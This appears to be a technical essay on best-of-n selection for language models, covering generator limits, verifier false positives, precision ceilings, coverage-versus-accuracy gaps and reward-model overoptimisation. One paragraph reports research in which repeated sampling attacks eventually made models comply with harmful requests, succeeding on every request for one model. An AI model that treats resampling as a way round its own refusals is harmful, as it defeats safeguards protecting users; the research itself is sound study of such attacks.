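# Verifier error and reward-model overoptimization as mimics of satisficing in best-of-n selection

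## Best-of-n selection, satisficing and the ambiguity of a flat quality curve

In best-of-n selection, a system produces n candidate answers to one question, a separate procedure scores each of them, and the highest-scoring candidate becomes the final answer. It is a way to get a better answer from a system whose answers vary in quality. Engineers mostly use it with large language models, which can give a different answer each time they run on the same prompt. It needs no further training, only money for more candidates. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's Law* calls it perhaps the simplest way to optimise a score, and reports that picking the best of 64 answers from WebGPT, a question-answering model that browses the web, beat OpenAI's reinforcement-learning version of the model.

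As n grows, the quality of the final answer usually rises and then levels off, and sometimes it falls. This can look like satisficing, or stopping once a good-enough answer is found, even though best-of-n selection always takes the answer with the highest score.

In a simple example, a programmer asks a language model for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the model writes ten drafts. The programmer runs every draft on five tests and keeps the one that passes the most, picking at random if several tie. Drafts 4 and 7 both pass all five, and the random pick is draft 4. But the tests contain only lists of odd length, and draft 4 returns the wrong number for lists of even length, while draft 7 is correct for both.

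The language model is the *generator* here, and the test suite is the *selector*, the component that scores the candidates and so determines which one is kept. A selector that checks whether an answer is right is a *verifier*, and its output can be pass/fail or a graded score. For tasks such as summarization, where answers are better or worse rather than right or wrong, developers tend to use a *reward model*, a second neural network trained, usually on human comparisons, to score how good each answer is. The *proxy score* is the score the selector assigns, which is five out of five for draft 4. *True quality* is how good the answer is by the standard that matters, which for this function is returning the right median for every list.

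Nobody can test a function on every possible input, so researchers who want to measure true quality usually withhold some information from the selector. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, selected programs using the ordinary unit tests of two programming benchmarks, then graded the chosen programs on a much larger hidden test suite. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) similarly uses public tests as one of its selectors and judges correctness by the public and private tests together. For open-ended writing, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They called the larger model's score the gold reward, and some later papers use that term for true quality.

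### Maximising and satisficing

Best-of-n is a maximising rule. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, define the chosen answer as the one with the largest reward r(x, y) among n independent draws y₁, …, yₙ for a problem x. The definition sets no minimum reward, so a draft that passes three tests wins if the other nine pass two each. The rule maximises the proxy score, so it selects for true quality only so far as the score tracks it.

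The classic alternative comes from economics. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected that there was no evidence that people performed the computations standard theory attributed to them. In most such theories, the chooser evaluates all the alternatives and then picks one. Simon suggested that people often meet their options in sequence and take the first satisfactory one, where an *aspiration level* sets what counts as satisfactory. His running example is someone selling a house who regards anything over $15,000 as satisfactory. One objection is that $25,000 is still better than $16,000. One of Simon's replies is that the seller may never have both offers at once, because each must be accepted or rejected before the next arrives.

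On Simon's account, the aspiration level tends to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and to fall when they are hard to find. In an appendix, he works out the best acceptance price for a seller who knows the distribution of future offers. It equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing today's offer and choosing well from then on. Stopping at "good enough" can therefore be optimal, given the right threshold. But Simon argued that real sellers rarely know enough to compute that threshold, and instead start high and adjust.

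Simon introduced the word *satisficing* the following year. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (Wall, 2021) breaks the idea into a sequential search, an aspiration level, a rule that stops the search at the first satisfactory option, and a limit on how many options the searcher will look at. *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice* (Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean, 2015) analyses a version in which a searcher who runs out of options without finding one that is good enough goes back and takes the best one seen. Ordinary maximising is then a limiting case of satisficing in which nothing counts as good enough. Similarly, threshold stopping with this fallback becomes best-of-n when the budget is n candidates and none can reach the threshold.

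Maximising and satisficing can also be combined. Simon allows for offers that arrive in batches. The seller maximises within a batch by picking out its highest offer, then satisfices between batches by deciding whether to accept that offer or wait for another batch.

If the programmer had tested each of the ten drafts as it arrived and stopped at the first perfect score, the result would have been draft 4, the same buggy function that best-of-ten picked. More generally, with a pass/fail verifier, a random pick among the accepted candidates is right exactly as often as the first accepted candidate. Iyengar (2026) uses this equivalence in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* to prove a formula for best-of-n success. Papers on language models do not always distinguish best-of-n from stopping at the first acceptable candidate. For example, Stroebl and colleagues describe resampling as generating candidates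 "until one is satisfactory", which is a stopping rule.

### What can flatten the curve

A plot of true quality against n often goes flat, and the gap between what the candidates contain and what the system returns can be very large. On a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, Iyengar shows *coverage*, the probability that at least one candidate is correct, reaching 98% for a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The selector was a majority vote, which scores an answer by how many other candidates agree with it, and its accuracy stalled near 43%. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call the difference between coverage and accuracy the identifiability gap, which is the share of problems where the model produces a right answer but the system fails to return it. The vote counted every candidate, so the system had not settled for a good-enough answer, though someone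 who saw only the accuracy curve might reasonably guess that it had.

At least three things could produce a line like that, and the median function can illustrate each.

- **Generator limit.** Every draft makes the same mistake with even-length lists, and so would the thousandth. The candidates contain nothing better to choose.
- **Selector error.** Draft 7 is correct and sits in the pile, but the tests cannot tell it from draft 4.
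- **Early stopping.** The programmer's script halts at draft 4, and the model never writes draft 7.

A generator limit, selector error and early stopping can all affect a real system at once. Iyengar writes the chance of success as the probability that a correct candidate exists times the probability that the selector picks it if it does. A generator limit holds down the first factor, and selector error holds down the second. Early stopping instead makes the number of candidates drawn smaller than the n on the chart.

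The cause of a flat quality curve matters because different causes would call for different remedies. The table applies when only one cause is acting.

| Cause of the plateau | Larger budget | Better selector | Better generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator limit | No gain | No gain | Gain |
| Selector error | No gain, and sometimes a loss | Gain | Usually some gain, since more of the high-scoring answers are right |
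| Early stopping | No gain, because the extra budget goes unspent | Some gain if the accepted answers were worse than their scores | Mostly a shorter search |

The entries in the "larger budget" column are nearly the same, so a plot of quality against n, which varies only the budget, does little to distinguish the cases in the table. An early stopper would improve with a higher aspiration level, but the plot doesn't vary that level.

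Misdiagnosing the cause of a flat quality curve can lead to the wrong fix. Even when the selector is correctly identified as the cause, improving it helps only if the improvement adds information the old selector lacked. Iyengar compared a single call to an AI judge with the majority verdict of nine calls. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using nine calls raised the share of correct final answers by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it changed the share by between −0.3 and +0.1 points across the candidate counts tried. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were judged correct by at least six of the eight judges in the pool, so asking again mostly repeated the mistake.

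Shared failures also limit the gain from a second generator. Adding Gemma-7B to Llama-3-8B-Instruct would have gained 5 points if the two models had failed independently, but they tended to fail on the same problems, and the actual gain was 1.6 points.

Extrapolating the early part of the curve does not remove the need to know why it flattens. In tests with a simulated imperfect verifier, where success must eventually level off, Iyengar fitted a power law to a small pilot. The fitted curve kept rising, and its forecasts were off by an average of 7.6 points over budgets up to 8,192 candidates. Forecasts from a model of the verifier's errors, fitted to the same kind of pilot, were off by an average of 1.9 points.

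### How much the observer can see

Whether someone can tell the causes of a plateau apart depends on what they have access to, and people who argue about plateaus often have quite different access.

Someone with **full records** has every candidate in the order the generator produced it, with its proxy score, and can grade the candidates for true quality. Developers running in-house experiments are usually in this position. In the median function example, they could see whether draft 7 existed and scored the same as draft 4, or whether the list ended at draft 4.

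Someone with **budget control** can set n, or a price or effort setting that stands in for it, but sees only the final answer. A customer of a commercial service may have this level of access. The customer can raise the budget and grade the answers, but cannot see the candidates the system didn't select or tell whether it used the budget at all.

A reader with only a **bare curve** has a chart of quality against n, perhaps from a published paper, and cannot run any experiments. The chart also averages over tasks. Yano and colleagues show that the success rate on a single problem can rise steadily with n, fall steadily, dip and recover, or rise and then fall, depending on how the scores of right and wrong answers are distributed. The average over a mixture of such problems could therefore look flat even if hardly any of the individual curves are flat.

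Economists have faced the same problem in studying human choices. Choosing one option over another normally reveals a preference, but Caplin and Dean (2011) point out in *Search, choice, and revealed preference* that the chooser may simply not have known a better option was there. Aguiar and colleagues note that satisficing cannot be distinguished from maximising using ordinary choice data, which record only what people picked from each set of options.

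Caplin, Dean and Martin, in *Search and Satisficing*, addressed this ambiguity by recording how people's choices changed as they searched. They asked students to choose among 10, 20 or 40 sums of money, each written as a string of additions and subtractions. In the plain version of the task, the students missed the largest sum almost 38% of the time. They could have been stopping early, or looking at every option and getting the arithmetic wrong, which is the human counterpart of selector error. In another version, the experimenters paid students according to the option they had selected at a random, undisclosed moment, which gave them a reason to keep their current favourite selected throughout. The students nearly always switched from lower sums to higher ones, and most stopped once they had found a sum above some fixed level. The arithmetic-error account needed implausibly large errors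 to fit the data, and even then it predicted better choices from the large, complicated sets than the students made. Early stopping was therefore the better explanation for these students.

### Measuring how hard the selection pushes

Many published curves have the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, on the horizontal axis instead of n. It measures how far selection has moved the output from what the generator would ordinarily produce. To compute it, one takes the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is with selection than from the generator alone, then averages over the answers that the system with selection returns. The result is zero if selection changes nothing, and it is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. OpenAI describes it as a measure of "how much optimization we have done".

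For best-of-n the usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the generator's own distribution is log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive this, each possible answer is given a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the generator's answers that score below it. The rank of a single draw is uniformly distributed, while the rank of the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n draws, which is log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u, and that average is −1/n. The formula gives 1.40 nats at n = 10, 3.62 at n = 100 and 5.91 at n = 1,000. Beyond that, a tenfold increase in candidates adds only about 2.3 nats, so reaching 10 nats takes roughly 60,000 candidates.

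The formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although papers often state it as an equality. It is close to the true divergence when the generator rarely produces the same answer twice, but can be far above it otherwise. Their simplest counterexample to the equality is a generator with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Even if selection always returns the better answer, the true divergence is only log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps increasing with n.

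Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, so equal KL does not mean equal optimisation pressure. The divergence also depends on the stopping rule. According to a result given by OpenAI, keeping the first candidate that falls in an acceptable set produces a divergence of −log p, where p is the chance that a single draw falls in that set. If one draft in ten passes the tests, the divergence is 2.30 nats, whether the budget allows a hundred drafts or a million. An observer who mistook this system for best-of-1,000 with finely graded scores would put its divergence at 5.91 nats.

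## Limits set by the generator

Even if the selector always returned the best candidate in the pool, the quality curve would flatten as n grew, because each new candidate would be less likely to beat the best one so far. Every best-of-n system has some flattening of this kind, so anyone who attributes a plateau to the selector or to early stopping has to subtract it first.

### Right and wrong answers

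Take one question that the generator answers correctly with probability p on each try. If the tries are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one in ten drafts of the median function handles even-length lists correctly, a set of ten drafts includes a correct one 65% of the time, a set of 22 does 90% of the time, and a set of 44 does 99% of the time. Going from 22 to 44 drafts therefore adds nine percentage points, and another 22 drafts add less than one.

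Researchers can plot this curve without rerunning the generator at every n. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew a single set of up to 10,000 candidates per question, counted the correct ones, and calculated the probability that a random subset of n would contain at least one. With N candidates of which c are correct, that probability is 1 − (N − c choose n)/(N choose n). Substituting c/N for p in the first formula would underestimate coverage on average.

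### Questions of unequal difficulty

A benchmark score is an average over many questions, and it flattens much sooner than the single-question formula suggests. If one question has p = 0.54 and another has p = 0, the average p is 0.27, for which the formula gives 96% coverage at ten tries. The actual coverage is 50%, because the first question almost certainly has a correct candidate by then and the second never will.

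Llama-3-8B-Instruct averages 27% per try on 128 problems from MATH, the competition mathematics benchmark. Iyengar measured its coverage at ten tries as 61%, rather than the 96% expected if every problem were equally hard, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Bay and Yearick prove that, for a given average success rate per try, any spread in difficulty lowers coverage at two or more tries, and a wider spread lowers it further.

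The correlation between two tries at the same question measures the spread in difficulty. It is 0 if all questions are equally hard, and 1 if the generator solves each question either always or never. For this model on MATH it is 0.48. A beta distribution of difficulty with that correlation and a 27% average gives about 59% coverage at ten tries, so the spread accounts for nearly all of the shortfall from the 96% expected if all questions were equally hard. The fit is worse at 10,000 tries, where it leaves 5 or 6% of questions unsolved, while the measured figure is under 2%.

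More recent models can show an even wider spread. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems, and the median correlation was 0.744. The runs used a fairly low temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is), so the correlation might be lower at the temperatures people usually choose for repeated sampling.

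The spread also changes the shape of the curve. After n tries, the unsolved questions are mostly those with p below about 1/n. Going from 100 tries to 1,000 therefore adds questions with p between roughly 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and the gain depends on how many of those the benchmark contains. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) show that the chance of failure falls exponentially on each question, but the average failure rate falls only as a power law, n^(−b), if the density of questions near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). With b = 1/2, halving the failures takes four times as many tries, and with b = 1/4 it takes sixteen times as many.

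Schaeffer and colleagues also reported an exception to the power law. In data on repeated attempts to make models comply with harmful requests, the average success rate followed a power law for most models but rose faster for Llama 3 8B. The attacks on that model had succeeded for every request within the attempt budget, so there was no tail of nearly impossible requests to slow the rise in the average.

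### Questions the generator never gets right

If p is exactly zero for a question, more candidates don't help. Bay and Yearick prove that coverage approaches one minus the share of such questions, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) derives the same limit. If a fifth of the questions have p = 0, coverage can't exceed 80%.

It is hard to know that p is zero, because even 10,000 failures in a row show only that p is probably below about 0.0003. After ten candidates, the 44 MATH problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost never solved would look like a hard limit, but after 10,000 the model had solved all but two of the 128 problems at least once. Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every possible text a nonzero probability would reach full coverage with unlimited samples. So for language models the limit is mostly practical and depends on how many samples can be drawn.

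The limit set by the generator can still be severe. The Pythia models, a family of small open models, solved none of the programming problems in the CodeContests benchmark, even with 10,000 tries at each. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, Iyengar counted 26 that none of 175 submitted systems had resolved.

Some apparent generator limits are grading errors. Llama-3-70B-Instruct was marked wrong 10,000 times on exactly one of 128 grade-school mathematics problems, and Brown and colleagues found that the answer key for that problem was wrong. They also ran the solutions that CodeContests lists as correct through its tests, and for 35 of 122 problems, at least one of these solutions failed.

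Training can also raise or lower the limit. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) studies reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. It reports success at budgets from 1 to 256 tries because single-try accuracy and high-budget coverage can move in opposite directions. If training raised single-try accuracy but lowered high-budget coverage, the model's success rate would start higher and flatten sooner as the budget grew, even with a perfect selector.

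### Graded quality

When answers are graded by quality, a simple model treats each candidate's quality as a draw from a normal distribution. The expected quality of the best of n candidates is then the generator's mean plus its standard deviation times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, which depends only on n.

A table from the University of Washington gives an expected maximum of 1.54 for ten draws. For 100 draws, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives an expected gap of 5.015 between the lowest and the highest, and by symmetry the expected maximum is half of that, 2.51. For 1,000 draws, the formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives 3.24. The last column of the table below shows a different generator, whose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

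| Candidates | Best of n, normal quality (standard deviations above the mean) | Gain over the row above | Best of n, quality uniform from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 | 0.999 |

Each tenfold increase in n adds less to the expected maximum because high values in a normal distribution become rare so quickly. The chance that one draw exceeds z falls roughly as e^(−z²/2). The best of n draws is usually near the level that one draw in n exceeds, and setting e^(−z²/2) equal to 1/n gives z = √(2 ln n). Each tenfold increase in n adds the same amount to ln n, so it adds less to the square root than the one before. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives √(2 ln n) as an upper bound and describes it as a poor estimate for small samples. At n = 10, the bound is 2.15, well above the true value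 of 1.54.

Under this model the curve never goes completely flat, but it can easily look flat. If a generator's answers have a standard deviation of 2 points on a 100-point scale, going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds about 1.5 points, which a small evaluation could miss. The curve also bends when plotted against log n or KL divergence, so a bend on such a chart is not evidence of a bad selector.

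For best-of-n selection, the normal model needs to fit the upper tail of the scores. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) drew 5,000 continuations of partial answers to a competition problem and scored them with a reward model. The bulk of the scores was irregular, but the upper tail closely matched a normal distribution. These were proxy scores, so the match is weaker evidence about true quality.

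The best score rises even more slowly with n when the generator mixes several approaches. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) models the scores as a mixture of normal distributions, and the component with the heaviest upper tail eventually produces the maximum. Only draws from that component count in the large-n formula. If one draft in a hundred takes the promising approach, only about ten of a thousand drafts count.

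### Ceilings and repeated answers

The uniform column in the table has a true plateau. The expected best is n/(n + 1), so with 100 candidates it is within 0.01 of the maximum and the remaining gain is negligible. Quality also plateaus whenever it has an upper bound that the generator can get close to, such as full marks on a rubric. Right/wrong grading is the extreme case, since no further candidate can improve on a correct one.

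Repetition can produce a plateau well below the best possible quality. For a small Llama model answering MATH-500 problems, Bay and Yearick found that 256 candidates typically amounted to only about thirteen distinct answers. Their count gives less weight to rare answers, and equals the ordinary count when all answers are equally common. If a generator had exactly thirteen equally common answers, with qualities drawn from a normal distribution, 60 candidates would include 99% of them on average. The best of the thirteen would average 1.67 standard deviations above the mean, and sampling more candidates could not produce a better answer. The best of 100 candidates of independent quality would average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean.

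The coverage formula assumes that tries are independent. It fails when they depend on one another, for example because a system returns a cached answer, and n then overstates the number of real attempts. Repeated answers alone don't break the formula, because a wrong answer that keeps coming up is already counted in 1 − p. Bay and Yearick checked for one kind of dependence by comparing five separate sessions of the same model, and found that a problem's success rate varied between sessions little more than it would by chance. Iyengar's formulas also assume independent candidates, and Iyengar warns that duplicates within a task could bias them, especially at large n.

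In *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, Parsa and Rezaei (2026) measured how much a model can miss by repeating itself. They had a language model write 512 criticisms of each of ten research papers, then checked how many of the 178 issues raised by human reviewers appeared among them. Only 12.8% of the criticisms were distinct, and they covered 44.9% of the issues. A second pipeline rejected near-repeats, told the model which points it had already made, and continued until it had 512 distinct criticisms per paper. These covered 78.7% of the issues, but the pipeline used over five times as many tokens, and the last 128 criticisms per paper added only nine issues across all ten papers. Repeats probably hurt more here than in ordinary best-of-n, because the aim was to find many different issues rather than one good answer.

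Varying the prompt is one way to get more varied samples. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) found the largest best-of-n gains when each prompt carried a different idea relevant to the task. The gains were smaller when the additions only rephrased the question or had too little to do with it.

### Coverage against selected accuracy

Coverage is the accuracy a perfect selector would achieve, so comparing it with the accuracy of the selected answers shows how many errors come from the generator and how many from the selector. In the best-known comparison, Brown and colleagues tried three selectors on the mathematics problems: majority voting, best-of-n with a reward model, and a vote weighted by reward-model scores. Accuracy levelled off at around 100 candidates with all three, while coverage rose past 95%. The table breaks down their MATH results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct,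 using the selector that improved the most.

| Share of MATH problems | 100 candidates | 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No correct candidate in the pool | 17.1% | 1.6% |
| Correct candidate in the pool, wrong answer returned | 42.4% | 57.0% |
| Right answer returned | 40.5% | 41.4% |

As the number of candidates grew from 100 to 10,000, the generator's share of the errors nearly disappeared, but the system's accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. When accuracy stays flat while coverage rises, the generator is not the limit, provided that coverage counts only candidates the selector saw. The generator would have been the limit if both curves had flattened at the same height. Comparing accuracy with coverage also works as a general test of selectors on a fixed pool of candidates.

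Coverage on mathematics problems can include lucky guesses, since the grader checks only the final number. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions in which the model had answered a grade-school problem correctly, and the reasoning was valid in over 90% of them. They didn't do this for the harder MATH problems, where lucky guesses may be more common.

Later measurements show the same gap. The gap Iyengar reports for MATH, between 43% and 98%, comes from a 2026 reanalysis of the same samples. In Bay and Yearick's reanalysis of the grade-school samples, the vote's accuracy levelled off at 87% for the 8B model, while coverage was essentially 100%. On MATH-500, their small Llama model reached 88% coverage in 256 tries, but the vote's accuracy levelled off at about 45% by 64. A vote converges on the generator's most common answer, so once that answer is clear, more candidates don't change the result.

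The gap doesn't depend on voting. Parsa and Rezaei asked language models to cut a pool of 256 criticisms down to 32. The full pool covered 79.3% of the reviewers' issues, weighted by seriousness, and the best possible choice of 32 covered the same share. The models' choices covered only 40 to 44%. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that, in general, repeated sampling supplies coverage, but picking out the right candidate takes separate information about quality, such as a test or a proof check. Selectors with too little of this information give top scores to some wrong answers.

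A better generator may make little difference to the answers people receive. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), switching the generator from 7 billion to 14 billion parameters raised coverage at 16 candidates by 2.80 points. With the same learned selector, accuracy rose by only 0.58 points, with a confidence interval from −1.36 to 2.54, so the true effect could be zero.

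## Verifiers that accept wrong answers

A pass/fail verifier gives every passing answer the same score, so the scores can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones that pass. Drawing more candidates brings in more of both. Accuracy then levels off below coverage, at a value that depends on the error rates of both the verifier and the generator.

### The precision ceiling

Take one question, and let p be the generator's solve rate on it, the chance that a single candidate is right. The verifier's *true positive rate* t is the share of right answers that pass, and its *false positive rate* f is the share of wrong answers that pass. A candidate is right and passes with probability

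a = tp,

and it passes, right or wrong, with probability

s = a + f(1 − p).

Suppose a system draws n candidates, returns one at random from those that pass, and returns nothing if none does. Since a random pick does as well as the first candidate to pass, it is enough to work out how often the first one is right. For the first pass to come at draw k, the k − 1 candidates before it must all fail, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1). Draw k must then be right and pass, which has probability a. Adding a(1 − s)^(k−1) over k from 1 to n gives

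success = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ⁿ).

The factor 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ is the chance that at least one candidate passes, and it approaches 1 as n grows. The factor a/s is the verifier's *precision*, the share of passing answers that are right. It does not depend on n, and Iyengar calls it the precision ceiling because the success rate can't exceed it.

For example, if the generator solves the question one time in ten (p = 0.1) and the verifier passes 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, then a = 0.09, s = 0.135 and the ceiling is two thirds.

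| Candidates | Chance that something passes | Success | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.67 | 0.995 |

With 50 candidates, the pool almost always contains a correct answer, but the system returns a wrong one a third of the time. On a chart, this would look like a system that stops after about 30 candidates, although it checks all 50.

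The ceiling is easier to understand as odds. Among passing answers, the odds of right to wrong are

(p/(1 − p)) × (t/f).

In the example, the odds are 1/9 × 18, or two to one. The same verifier would have a ceiling of 95% on a question the generator solves half the time, and 15% on one it solves one time in a hundred. A verifier that looks good on easy questions can therefore be nearly useless on hard ones, which are the main reason to draw many candidates.

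If no wrong answer ever passes, as with a formal proof checker, f is zero and the ceiling is 1. Rejecting right answers then only slows the search, because the system can keep drawing samples. Stroebl and colleagues give this as a reason to worry less about rejected right answers than about accepted wrong ones. But when f is above zero, rejecting right answers also lowers the ceiling. Halving t in the example would reduce the odds to one to one.

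Rejections hurt most when there are few candidates. Iyengar used a language model to verify a coding agent's single attempts on SWE-bench Verified. Filtering out the patches the verifier rejected cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, since there was no second attempt to fall back on. Iyengar's planning method chose no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

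At small n, a verifier that accepts some wrong answers is hard to tell from one that accepts none. Iyengar proves that false positives lower success by at most nf. In the example, success with two candidates is 0.168, compared with 0.172 if f were zero. The ceiling is therefore hard to estimate from the start of the curve.

On a benchmark, the plateau is the average of a/s over the questions, and the curve can approach it slowly if f varies a lot. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs on the public tests of CodeContests and found that f was zero for most problems but large for a few. In such a case, the curve can keep rising slowly because on some questions a wrong answer passes only after a very large number of candidates.

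The plateau disappears if evaluators grade the final answers with the same verifier that selected them. They would then be measuring the chance that at least one candidate passes, which in the example is 99.9% at 50 candidates, while the true success rate is 67%. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would have seen no gap if they had used the same tests for selection and grading.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) reach the same limit by a different method in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*. They treat selection as moving probability from the generator's usual answers to the right ones, and examine how the result changes when the system is allowed to move it further. Beyond a certain point, in what they call the saturation regime, more freedom makes no difference. For a system that draws until an answer passes, the remaining error is f(1 − p)/s, or one third in the example.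 They also show that such a system needs 1/s draws on average, which is 7.4 here and 10 with a perfect verifier, so false positives shorten the search as well as making it less accurate.

### Weak models and fixed tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling for real models on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended HumanEval+ and MBPP+ tests as the truth. The models ranged from small open ones such as Vicuna-7B to GPT-4o, and each generated at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. Among the programs that passed the original tests, they calculated the share that also passed the extended ones, which is the accuracy a model would reach with an unlimited number of candidates.

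The share was lower for weaker models, and it rose almost linearly with single-try accuracy across several model families. Many of the weaker models had a ceiling below GPT-4o's single-try accuracy, so no number of candidates would let them catch up. The argument doesn't depend on these particular models, which are now old. A strong model's first answer beats any amount of resampling from a weak model if the strong model's single-try accuracy is higher than the weak model's precision. In the earlier example, a model that is right 70% of the time would meet this condition.

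Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. The original tests had a precision below 90% on 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, and the link between capability and precision was stronger on those tasks. Better tests would presumably shrink the gap. The ceilings for the weakest models are uncertain because on some tasks none of their programs passed. Even after 1,000 tries per task, Command Light had no passing program on many tasks.

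The wrong programs that passed had fairly ordinary bugs. In one HumanEval task, programs had to return the positive numbers in a list. One program converted the numbers to integers first, and it passed because the original tests contained only integers. Another program sorted number words correctly but dropped any repeats. A third gave the right output but ran too slowly on large inputs. Programs like these also followed instructions about naming, line length and comments less often than correct programs.

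Human programmers wrote the tests in this study. Stroebl and colleagues note that deployed systems would often have to generate their own tests, which might also reject some correct programs. They did not study that case.

### When wrong answers carry a cost

A user may prefer no answer to a wrong one, for instance because a hidden bug costs more to find later than the program was worth. Stroebl and colleagues modelled this by giving a system 1 point for returning a right program, deducting c points for a wrong one, and giving 0 for returning nothing. They tried values of c from 0 to 8, allowed up to 200 attempts per HumanEval task, and averaged over 1,000 random orderings of the programs. At c = 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though the scoring had no penalty for making more attempts.

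As the number of allowed attempts increases, reward rises and then falls, but accuracy doesn't fall. The system returns the first program that passes, so extra attempts affect only tasks on which nothing has passed yet. An extra attempt can therefore replace a blank with a right or wrong answer, but it never replaces a right answer. When c = 0, reward equals accuracy, and the curve rises and flattens.

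If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer carries a penalty of c, an extra attempt is worth making only if more than c/(1 + c) of the answers it adds are right. This threshold is 50% at c = 1 and 80% at c = 4. The share of added answers that are right falls with more attempts, because easy tasks get accepted answers early, and on the hard tasks that remain, a larger share of the answers that pass are wrong.

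Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simplified model to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with a solve rate of 0.87, and 42% are hard, with a solve rate of 0.13. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. The values in the table are derived from these numbers.

| Attempts allowed | Right answer returned | Wrong answer returned | Right share of answers added by the last attempt | Reward at c = 1 |
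|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 84% | 0.449 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 58% | 0.472 |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 42% | 0.461 |
| 5 | 69.8% | 25.3% | 38% | 0.445 |
| No limit | 71.6% | 28.4% | 37% | 0.432 |

The reward peaks at two attempts, while accuracy keeps climbing towards 72%. If c is above about 5, even the first attempt loses more than it gains on average, and the best policy is to return nothing. Checking what the vertical axis measures therefore helps avoid mistaking a fall in reward for a loss of accuracy.

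The share of wrong answers among those returned rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B, but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, which could benefit from many more attempts when c was low. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive explanation for this difference. They also offer no evidence about which value of c fits a real deployment, so "five or fewer" applies to one assumed value of c and is not general advice.

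Bad answers can also build up with reward models. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, found that the number of best-of-n picks below a minimum standard of quality more than doubled as n rose from 1 to 32. A reward model trained on comparisons can rank a set of answers without indicating whether any of them is acceptable. Rho and Lee let annotators reject every answer in a set, and trained a reward model on those rejections as well as the comparisons. In their sentiment-writing experiment, a system that used this model and could decline to answer picked 70% fewer answers below the standard than ordinary best-of-n did.

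### Two quantities called the false positive rate

Some papers use "false positive rate" for f, the share of wrong answers that pass. Others use it for the share of passing answers that are wrong, which is 1 minus the precision. These two shares can move in opposite directions.

Stroebl and colleagues report the share of passing answers that are wrong, which is higher for weak models. Iyengar used the same HumanEval programs to measure the share of wrong answers that pass. This share rose with capability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Its rank correlation with solve rate was 0.97 across the 17 models, and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP. Iyengar presents the finding as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but it concerns a different quantity.

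Both findings can hold at once. The share of passing answers that are wrong is

f(1 − p)/(tp + f(1 − p)),

and a strong model has a larger f but far fewer wrong answers for f to act on. The table below uses Iyengar's two values of f with made-up solve rates of 10% and 90%, and assumes that every right program passes.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Solve rate, p | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Share of wrong answers that pass, f | 0.015 | 0.31 |
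| Chance that a candidate is wrong and passes | 0.0135 | 0.031 |
| Chance that a candidate is right and passes | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Share of passing answers that are wrong | 12% | 3% |

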